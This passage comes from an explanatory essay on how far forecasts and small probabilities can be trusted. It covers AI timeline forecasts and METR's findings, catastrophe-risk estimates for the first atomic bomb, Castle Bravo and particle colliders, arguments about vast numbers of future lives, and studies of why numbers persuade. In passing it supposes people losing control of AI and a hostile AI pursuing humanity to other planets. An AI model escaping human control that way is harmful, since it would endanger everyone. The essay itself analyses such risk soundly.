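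The largest reason was a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and found that its models' combined score on a set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

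The same group expected too much progress in 2025 and then too little in 2026. This is a good sign in one respect, because a group that only wanted to alarm people would probably have erred in only one direction. But it also suggests that the true uncertainty is wider than the forecasts imply.

The estimated 1.7 speedup from AI depends on two uncertain numbers. METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, and the same arithmetic then gives a speedup between 1.08 and 2.5. METR called the other number, 80 percent, a guess. Its public report omits the evidence for its view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

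The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much with research, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have gotten a one-time boost from training models to reason, with Anthropic getting it later. If so, forecasters shouldn't expect the faster progress to cause further acceleration.

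Lifland and colleagues supported their date with several simple extrapolations, most of which ended between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the extrapolations use data from the same company over the same short period, and if that period is unusual, they will all be wrong.

### When the trend line bends

Extending a trend did better than individual forecasters in the tournament, but nobody can tell from the trend when it will break. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022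 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. Over nine months, extending the old trend would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the new rate gives a fall of almost 0.12.

A sevenfold change in slope doesn't mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out what reinforcement learning then adds. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

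The break may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The steep part of the line would then be a period of catching up, which has to end. Broader indexes of ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers have proposed, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

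People who have seen all this evidence still disagree about the date. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Both thought the difference was not huge.

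The outcome will also be weak evidence about which of them to trust. If you trust the two equally now and treat Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50 percent, your trust in him should rise to 71 percent if the explosion comes before 2029 and fall to 38 percent if it doesn't.

### What a date can tell us about a catastrophe

The record of forecasts about AI timing bears mainly on the first of Carlsmith's six steps. If that step were certain, his total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, but the superforecasters' total would rise only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent. Their total stays low because of their estimates for the later steps, and scores on mathematics tests are not direct evidence about those.

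The date can matter indirectly, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe. Suppose Carlsmith therefore raised the third step, the difficulty of building safe systems, from 40 to 60 percent, and the fifth, the failure to contain the damage, from 40 to 50 percent. If the first step were also certain, his total would be 14.8 percent, almost three times the original. But those increases are new guesses about safety research and government, and predicting every benchmark correctly would not give someone special expertise in either.

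Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement in AI produces enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

A bad record on timing should still lower our trust in a forecaster somewhat. Someone who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score by 2025 may have assumed that technology generally changes slowly, and the skeptics in the 2023 debates used that assumption to argue that the risk was low. If it has failed for AI, the skeptics need another argument for their low risk estimates. Forecasters who correctly expected rapid progress have better support for the claim that powerful AI is near, but to show that people will lose control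 of it, they need evidence about how such systems behave and how well people can correct them.

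## Can a calculation support a one-in-a-billion risk or a stake of trillions of lives?

Most of the disputed probabilities for an AI catastrophe lie between a tenth of a percent and 50 percent. Other arguments about existential risk use more extreme numbers. Physicists have defended experiments by calculating that the chance of destroying the Earth is below one in many millions. Philosophers have counted trillions of future people and concluded that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a great deal.

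### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a global catastrophe. The formula of Ord and colleagues adds the risk from the case where the report's argument is flawed. In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000:

P(catastrophe) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

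The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent, but it matters for tiny probabilities because almost any mistake in estimating them means the true figure is higher.

One in 1,000 seems a fair guess for the chance that a single careful argument is flawed. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. Physicists probably check their work more carefully than this, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

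The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to guess. A reader who learns that an argument is worthless goes back to what they believed before reading it, so this risk is close to their prior. The table holds the report's answer fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
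| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Two people can therefore agree about the report and its reliability and still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000. The formula shows that the report's answer isn't enough, but using it to get a better answer requires another guess.

### Could the first atomic bomb have set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If fusion heated the air faster than the air could lose heat, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train across the country to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

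Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the group compared the energy fusion would produce at each temperature with the energy hot electrons would radiate away as X-rays, which escape easily because air is transparent to them. The losses always exceeded the gains, though the margin narrowed at very high temperatures. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the 1946 analysis had assumed.

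The conclusion was right, but nobody had measured the reaction by the time the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that even the 1946 analysis allowed a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way. Teller's group asked for further work but did not estimate a probability.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's magazine account of her 1959 interview with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports the figure as one in three million,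 which is nine times smaller.

Bethe wrote in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he blamed Compton instead, telling Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up. Kent thinks Compton probably did state the number, since he never corrected Buck in public, but doesn't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it.

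If Compton really would have accepted a three-in-a-million risk, he would have accepted an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, given a world population of roughly 2.3 billion. Whether that was reasonable during a war that killed tens of millions is debatable. But the three-in-a-million figure made a decision about the whole world look as though it rested on a measured probability, which the physics never provided.

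### The reaction that the Castle Bravo designers left out

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons. They had expected about 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), though other accounts of the expected yield range from 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. The authorities evacuated 236 islanders, and the fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September.

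Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the mistake to the fuel, whose lithium was only 40 percent lithium-6. The designers had neglected the contribution of the other isotope, lithium-7, which Ord and colleagues say supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics but applied it too narrowly. A theory can also fail, as when Lord Kelvin, working before anyone knew about radioactive heating, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. And arithmetic can fail, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

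Castle Bravo shows that leading experts can omit something important even when lives depend on their answer. It is weaker evidence against the ignition calculation, because the Castle Bravo forecast was a best estimate, whereas Teller's group deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. An omitted reaction would therefore have needed a larger effect to change the group's conclusion.

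### From the survival of the Moon to 120 expected deaths

In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was nearing completion at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert every nucleus it touched until it consumed the Earth. In a report commissioned by the laboratory, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" such disasters.

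Busza's group also offered a check that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Dar and colleagues argued from the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets from natural collisions would end up inside stars and destroy them. Both groups derived upper bounds on the risk from RHIC's planned ten years of operation. Kent multiplied such bounds by a world population of six billion.

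| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions: 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result: 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Busza and colleagues originally wrote that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent objected, and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Dar's group claimed that their bound, 2 in 100 million per decade, made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But over those 50 million decades the bound adds up to 1, so it did not rule out a high chance that the collider would destroy the Earth.

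The head of the CERN panel, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replied that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad. The multiplication is sound if the result is treated as an upper limit on expected deaths. The Moon's survival is consistent with zero risk, which current theory implies, so the table doesn't mean that anyone should have expected 120 deaths.

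Kent then looked for a standard consistent with existing safety rules. British rules for nuclear waste were meant to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a catastrophe that would kill six billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. Including future generations lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22.

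No single calculation can show that a risk is below 1 in 10^15. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk in the flawed case would have to be below 1 in 10^12 for the total to stay under that level. The argument would therefore convince only people who already believe the risk is that low, and they hardly need it.

The collider arguments contained flaws. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described ways in which strangelets might evade the astronomical bounds, and Busza's group accepted that all of the bounds would fail if strangelets had particularly unfortunate properties. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out.

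In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety arguments had also ignored the bias that arises because only survivors can examine their own past. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year. That is lower than Dar's bound of 2 in a billion a year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater than people thought.

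Physicists handled the next collider better. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened at CERN in 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether it could make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If it didn't evaporate, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If it were stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

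The danger is real only if all three arguments fail. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, but they still give more protection than one long argument that a single mistake could invalidate. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more work before the collider started. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

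Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, thinks attitudes have changed. He recalls colleagues in 2000 resisting even the elementary point that people should weigh a risk by its impact as well as its probability. He thinks CERN's old arguments would meet far stronger opposition today, partly because research centers on existential risk have opened since. For RHIC, he quotes a bound of 2 in 100,000, or about 100,000 expected deaths. He had corrected that bound to 1 in 100,000 in 2015, so the essay seems to repeat an old error. The factor of two doesn't affect his argument, but it suggests that errors can persist even in the work of someone who specializes in finding them.

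### Does this make it dangerous to drop a pencil?

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for the chance that a safety argument is flawed does not rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. It may seem to forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any argument that it is safe has some chance of being flawed. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which the pencil could do it. Without one, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two imaginary risks cancel.

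This answer works for pencils, but it is still hard to judge what counts as a plausible mechanism. Strangelets had one on paper, though every theorist who studied them thought some step in it was almost certainly false. An inventive critic can describe a mechanism for many kinds of research.

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous impact can support funding an experiment as well as stopping one, because the benefits can be as speculative as the risks. Kent accepts that RHIC had a small chance, perhaps greater than 1 in 10^15, of leading to a discovery that would save many lives. By 2026 he was using the same reasoning to argue for more physics research. He gives a 1 percent probability that physics beyond quantum theory will make computing much more powerful in the medium term. He would prefer people to make that discovery while they can still steer AI, and argues that even a probability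 a thousand times smaller might justify the research.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take a one-in-a-billion estimate at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the total risk to about one in ten million. This is a good reason to seek a second, independent argument whenever somebody proposes a specific way the world could be destroyed, but not to treat one in ten million as a measurement.

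### How many people have yet to be born?

In 1983 Sagan added a count of future lives to his case for smaller nuclear arsenals. He assumed a constant population, a lifespan of about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, which is typical of a successful species. That gave 500 trillion future people. He concluded that extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

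Bostrom went much further in a 2013 paper. If the Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, that makes 10^16 lives of a century each. He estimated that there could be at least 10^52 lives if civilization spreads through space and runs human minds on computers. Kent assumed ten billion people for a billion years and got 10^17 lives.

| Estimate | Future lives | Expected loss from a one-in-a-billion risk |
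|---|---|---|
| Sagan, ten million years on Earth | 5 × 10^14 | 500,000 |
| Bostrom, a billion years on Earth | 10^16 | 10 million |
| Kent, a billion years on Earth | 10^17 | 100 million |
| Bostrom, minds on computers in space | 10^52 | 10^43 |

A one-in-a-billion risk of human extinction would cause about eight expected deaths among people alive today. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

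Some people don't accept these totals because they don't think that failing to create a person harms anyone. Kent suggests testing one's own view by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. A person who says yes probably values future generations highly. But even someone who values future lives fully has to ask how likely those people are to exist.

### What does a safer century buy?

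Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, objects that these totals leave out most later dangers. Humanity must survive ten million centuries to reach 10^16 lives, and preventing a catastrophe in this century only gives it the chance to face the dangers of the next.

Suppose the risk is 10 percent in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 0.9, the chance of surviving this one and the next is 0.81, and so on. Adding these gives the expected number of centuries that humanity will survive:

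0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

If people reduce this century's risk from 10 to 9 percent and leave later risks unchanged, every term grows by the same proportion and the sum rises to 9.1. That adds a tenth of a century, or ten years. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

If a billion people live for a century each, as Bostrom assumes, ten extra years amount to 100 million lives. That is a huge benefit, but one percent of 10^16 lives is 100 trillion, a million times as much. Thorstad's correction leaves a strong case for reducing risk but removes most of what made the stakes look astronomical. Contrary to a common assumption, it also implies that the more dangerous we expect later centuries to be, the less it is worth to cut this century's risk by a percentage point.

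The usual reply is that the risk won't stay at 10 percent. Humanity might settle other planets, or learn to control its most dangerous technologies, and then be safe for a very long time. The table shows what happens if the risk eventually drops to 1 in 10,000 per century and stays there.

| Further centuries at 10 percent before the risk falls | Gain from removing one percentage point now |
|---|---|
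| None | 100 centuries |
| 4 | 66 centuries |
| 20 | 12 centuries |
| 50 | 0.6 centuries |
| The risk never falls | 0.1 centuries |

The reply can restore very large stakes, but only if the risk falls soon and steeply. Thorstad doubts we have good evidence for this. Living on other planets might protect people from an asteroid, for example, but not necessarily from a hostile AI that could follow them there.

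However, a defender of the large numbers doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Even a 1 percent chance that it will fall right after this century adds one century to the expected gain, ten times what the steady-risk case provides. As in Drake's survey of his lecture audiences, one extreme possibility accounts for most of the average. Calculating such an average correctly doesn't settle whether to act on it.

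### When the largest number should count for less

In Pascal's mugging, a story Yudkowsky invented, following such averages leads to an absurd decision. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number of victims so large that multiplying the probability by the stakes favors paying.

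To guard against this, Kent suggests that before acting on a huge expected value, people should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and should look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is just as large. The stranger's threat is easy to reject because there is no reason to expect that paying will prevent more deaths than refusing. Cases with a little evidence behind them are harder to judge.

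Karnofsky dealt with those cases in 2011, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that an estimate of a charity's value is only one piece of evidence, and that people should combine it with a prior based on what charities usually achieve. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the combined result should stay to the prior.

A simple version uses a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate of X has a typical error as large as X, the revised value is X / (1 + X²).

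| Estimated value | Revised value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Beyond a certain point, a more extreme estimate should impress us less, because its error grows along with it. People treat advertisements that promise a thousandfold return the same way.

But much of the discount comes from the bell-shaped prior, which makes enormous successes practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose instead that the value of projects follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that estimates are typically wrong by three orders. A claim that a project is ten billion times as good as a typical one then shrinks to a median of ten times. If the standard deviation for projects is also three orders, the claim shrinks only to 100,000 times. Karnofsky's argument gives a sound reason to discount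 poorly supported estimates, but the size of the discount depends on how much projects vary, which is another number that nobody has measured well.

He didn't conclude that people should ignore existential risk. The median superforecaster's 0.38 percent chance of extinction by AI would mean an expected loss of about 30 million people alive today. Someone who accepts even that low estimate has a strong reason to look for ways to reduce the risk, however much or little they value people who may live a million years from now.

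## Why do rough numbers persuade people?

The three-in-a-million figure for the first atomic bomb circulated for decades, although nobody produced a calculation behind it. Psychologists have run many experiments on why people trust numbers, but nearly all involved prices, job candidates, unemployment or disease. Applying the results to existential risk means assuming that people react to an extinction estimate much as they react to a hotel price. The main exception is a few surveys that asked people how likely they thought extinction was.

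### Why 2,611 miles sounds better than 2,600

In a 2014 paper, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people seem more confident when they give precise figures. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013) reports that 187 undergraduates read answers that other people had supposedly given to ten questions. Some answers were precise, such as 2,611 miles, and others were round, such as 2,600 miles. The students judged the people who gave precise answers to be more confident.

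In a second experiment, 163 participants guessed the prices of goods with help from an audience, as in the TV game show *The Price Is Right*. When they chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had suggested amounts like $63 over those who had suggested amounts like $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that the participants were responding to apparent confidence, which a charlatan can easily fake by adding digits.

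Zhang and Schwarz (2013) offer an explanation based on how conversation works. People assume that speakers have a reason for what they say, so a retailer who quotes $29.75 instead of $30 seems to mean exactly $29.75. People assume less intention behind an automated message.

The effect on advice held up in a later test. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment in which 195 people tended to rely more on more precise advice, apparently because they thought it was better. The experiment also tested whether too much precision would backfire and found that it did not, although it can in price negotiations, where an asking price with odd euros and cents makes experienced real-estate agents doubt the seller's competence.

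In experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), participants were generally at least as willing to follow a numerical forecast when it came with a range. Someone who puts the risk of extinction "somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent" therefore won't necessarily be less persuasive than someone who gives a single number. But Gaertig and Simmons also cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check the advisers' accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, so someone who writes "1.56 percent" at the end of six guesses may sound better informed than someone who writes "about 2 percent".

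### An equation that meant nothing

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, suspected that people in fields with little mathematical training were too impressed by formulas. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labor market. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one about how a fishing and hunting people share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. They rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

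Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation for "sequential effects", taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract had mentioned such effects, and the equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either one.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the effect is small, about 0.2 standard deviations. A 95 percent range for the average difference is roughly 2 to 8 points.

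| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

Experience of reading research didn't protect people. Those who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed as those who had read 10 to 100. Mathematical training seems to have helped, though Eriksson didn't test this directly, and people who choose mathematics may also differ in other ways. He cites a similar result for psychology, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

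The experiment suggests that readers who can't follow a formula may treat its presence as a sign of quality. It doesn't show that readers overrate the Drake equation or Carlsmith's six steps, since those aren't nonsense. Product models like these have less of this problem than most mathematics, because anyone who can multiply can check the arithmetic. Judging the inputs is the hard part, and a mathematics degree doesn't help much with that.

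### When only one side of a choice has numbers

Numbers can also affect a decision without making anyone seem more expert. In *Does counting change what counts*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In each, people chose between two options, such as a cheap hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. The researchers varied which quality, here price or rating, appeared as a number, and showed the other in equivalent words, letters or pictures.

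Participants consistently moved toward the option that was better on the numerical quality.

| Option | Share choosing it when its advantage was a number | Share choosing it when the other option's advantage was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
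| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Job candidate with the better mathematics score | 66.5% | 54.5% |

The first four choices were hypothetical. In the fifth, participants hired another person and earned real money, five cents for each trivia question that person answered correctly. Mathematics scores predicted trivia performance better than the other score did, so participants who saw the other score as a number made worse hires and earned 6 percent less.

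The choice between employees provides the clearest evidence of distortion, because Chang and colleagues added two comparison groups. When both qualities were given as numbers, 27.9 percent chose the employee more likely to advance, and when both were given in words, 32.7 percent did. The format mattered much less when it was the same for both qualities. The researchers also told participants what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" stood for 95 percent, so they didn't have to guess.

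Chang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to ease of comparison, since anyone can see that 95 is 15 more than 80. The effect weakened when they made the scores awkward to compare by using fractions such as 23/92 and 51/68. It persisted when they replaced a price of $35 with a range of $25 to $45, so false precision was not the main cause. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, but actual skill with numbers made no clear difference.

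That last result matters here because many of the people who make and read existential risk estimates like working with numbers. Suppose a funder compares two grants, one with an estimated number of lives saved and another whose benefits the applicants can describe only in words, such as better relations between nuclear powers. If the hotel results carry over, the funder will lean toward the first grant even if the estimate is very rough and has a wide range. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with grants to reduce existential risk, and people who fund such work for a living may be more careful than people choosing a hotel.

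### Admitting uncertainty costs little trust

A forecaster might leave out the uncertainty in an estimate for fear that readers will stop trusting it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read an estimate about unemployment, tigers or global warming, such as that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

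Across the four experiments, giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source. Readers barely noticed when the only change was an added "estimated" or "around".

van der Bles and colleagues then tried a range in a live *BBC News* article about unemployment, which 1,531 readers rated. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9 percent, and others also saw that it was between 3.7 and 4.1 percent. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

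These experiments concerned facts that somebody could in principle count, and their ranges were narrow. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, studied something closer to a forecast. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they asked 10,519 people in 12 countries about an estimate that 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34 percent. Giving the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a general statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26.

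In a second study, Kerr and colleagues asked 2,309 people in Britain about average daily deaths. Some of them saw a forecast of 591 for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Participants generally considered the forecast more uncertain than a figure for the past week but trusted it just as much, and adding the range made no significant difference. Expressing the uncertainty in words again lowered trust in the number.

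So a forecaster appears to gain very little by hiding a range, but showing one may also tell readers less than the forecaster hopes. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of their unemployment range, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was did not reliably change. They had no context for judging whether a range was large. Similarly, a reader might notice that Carlsmith's 5 percent came with a range but not how wide it was.

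### Adding up the ways to die

The person who builds a model can also be misled. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Some estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, or an unnatural one, while others estimated the probabilities of more specific causes.

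| Category | Estimate for the whole category | Estimates for its parts | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11% | 53% |

The parts cover the same deaths as the whole, so their probabilities should add up to the same figure. But the students gave accidents alone as high a probability as all unnatural causes together. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings to mind possibilities they would otherwise overlook or underrate. Here the added detail made the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate, since the true share was below 10 percent.

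Doctors make the same mistake. Tversky and Koehler describe an experiment in which 59 physicians read about a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other half saw three more diagnoses on the list. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although these covered the same possibilities that the first group had put at 50 percent.

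Listing more examples doesn't always raise a probability estimate. In experiments published in 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues asked people for a single probability for a whole category, with or without examples. Naming typical examples made no reliable difference, and naming unusual ones lowered the estimate, perhaps because people thought mainly of the weak examples. An analyst who estimates each possibility separately and adds the results is therefore more likely to overestimate the total than one who only mentions a few examples.

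People can easily make this error when they model existential risk. Someone who lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives each 2 percent and treats them as mutually exclusive arrives at 20 percent, but might have said 5 percent if asked about the whole category. Here the error makes the outcome look too likely, whereas Yudkowsky complained that multiplying many steps makes an outcome look too unlikely. An analyst can push the answer up by listing more routes, or down by splitting one route into more steps, without learning anything new.

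### The branches nobody missed

Engineers use a fault tree to trace a failure back to its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people, mostly students, a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

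The researchers gave other participants a tree with three of the named branches removed. These participants should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", which was still on the tree. For instance, people who saw the full tree assigned a total of 39 percent to the starting system, ignition and vandalism, and 7.8 percent to all other problems. People who never saw those three branches should therefore have assigned about 46.8 percent to all other problems.

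| Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Participants moved only about a sixth of the missing probability in the first case and a little over a quarter in the second. They were not suspicious enough even when the battery, one of the first things most drivers would check, was missing. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

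This experiment probably has the most direct lesson for existential risk. Cars fail to start every day, everyone in the experiment could have thought of the missing causes, and the tree had a branch for them. Extinction has never happened to us, and many models have no branch for causes that nobody has thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction that made the bomb much more powerful than they expected, even though they knew their subject far better than Fischhoff's participants knew cars. Telling an analyst to "consider what might be missing" is unlikely to be enough, since the branch labeled "all other problems" already gave participants that prompt.

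### Five percent or one in 15 million

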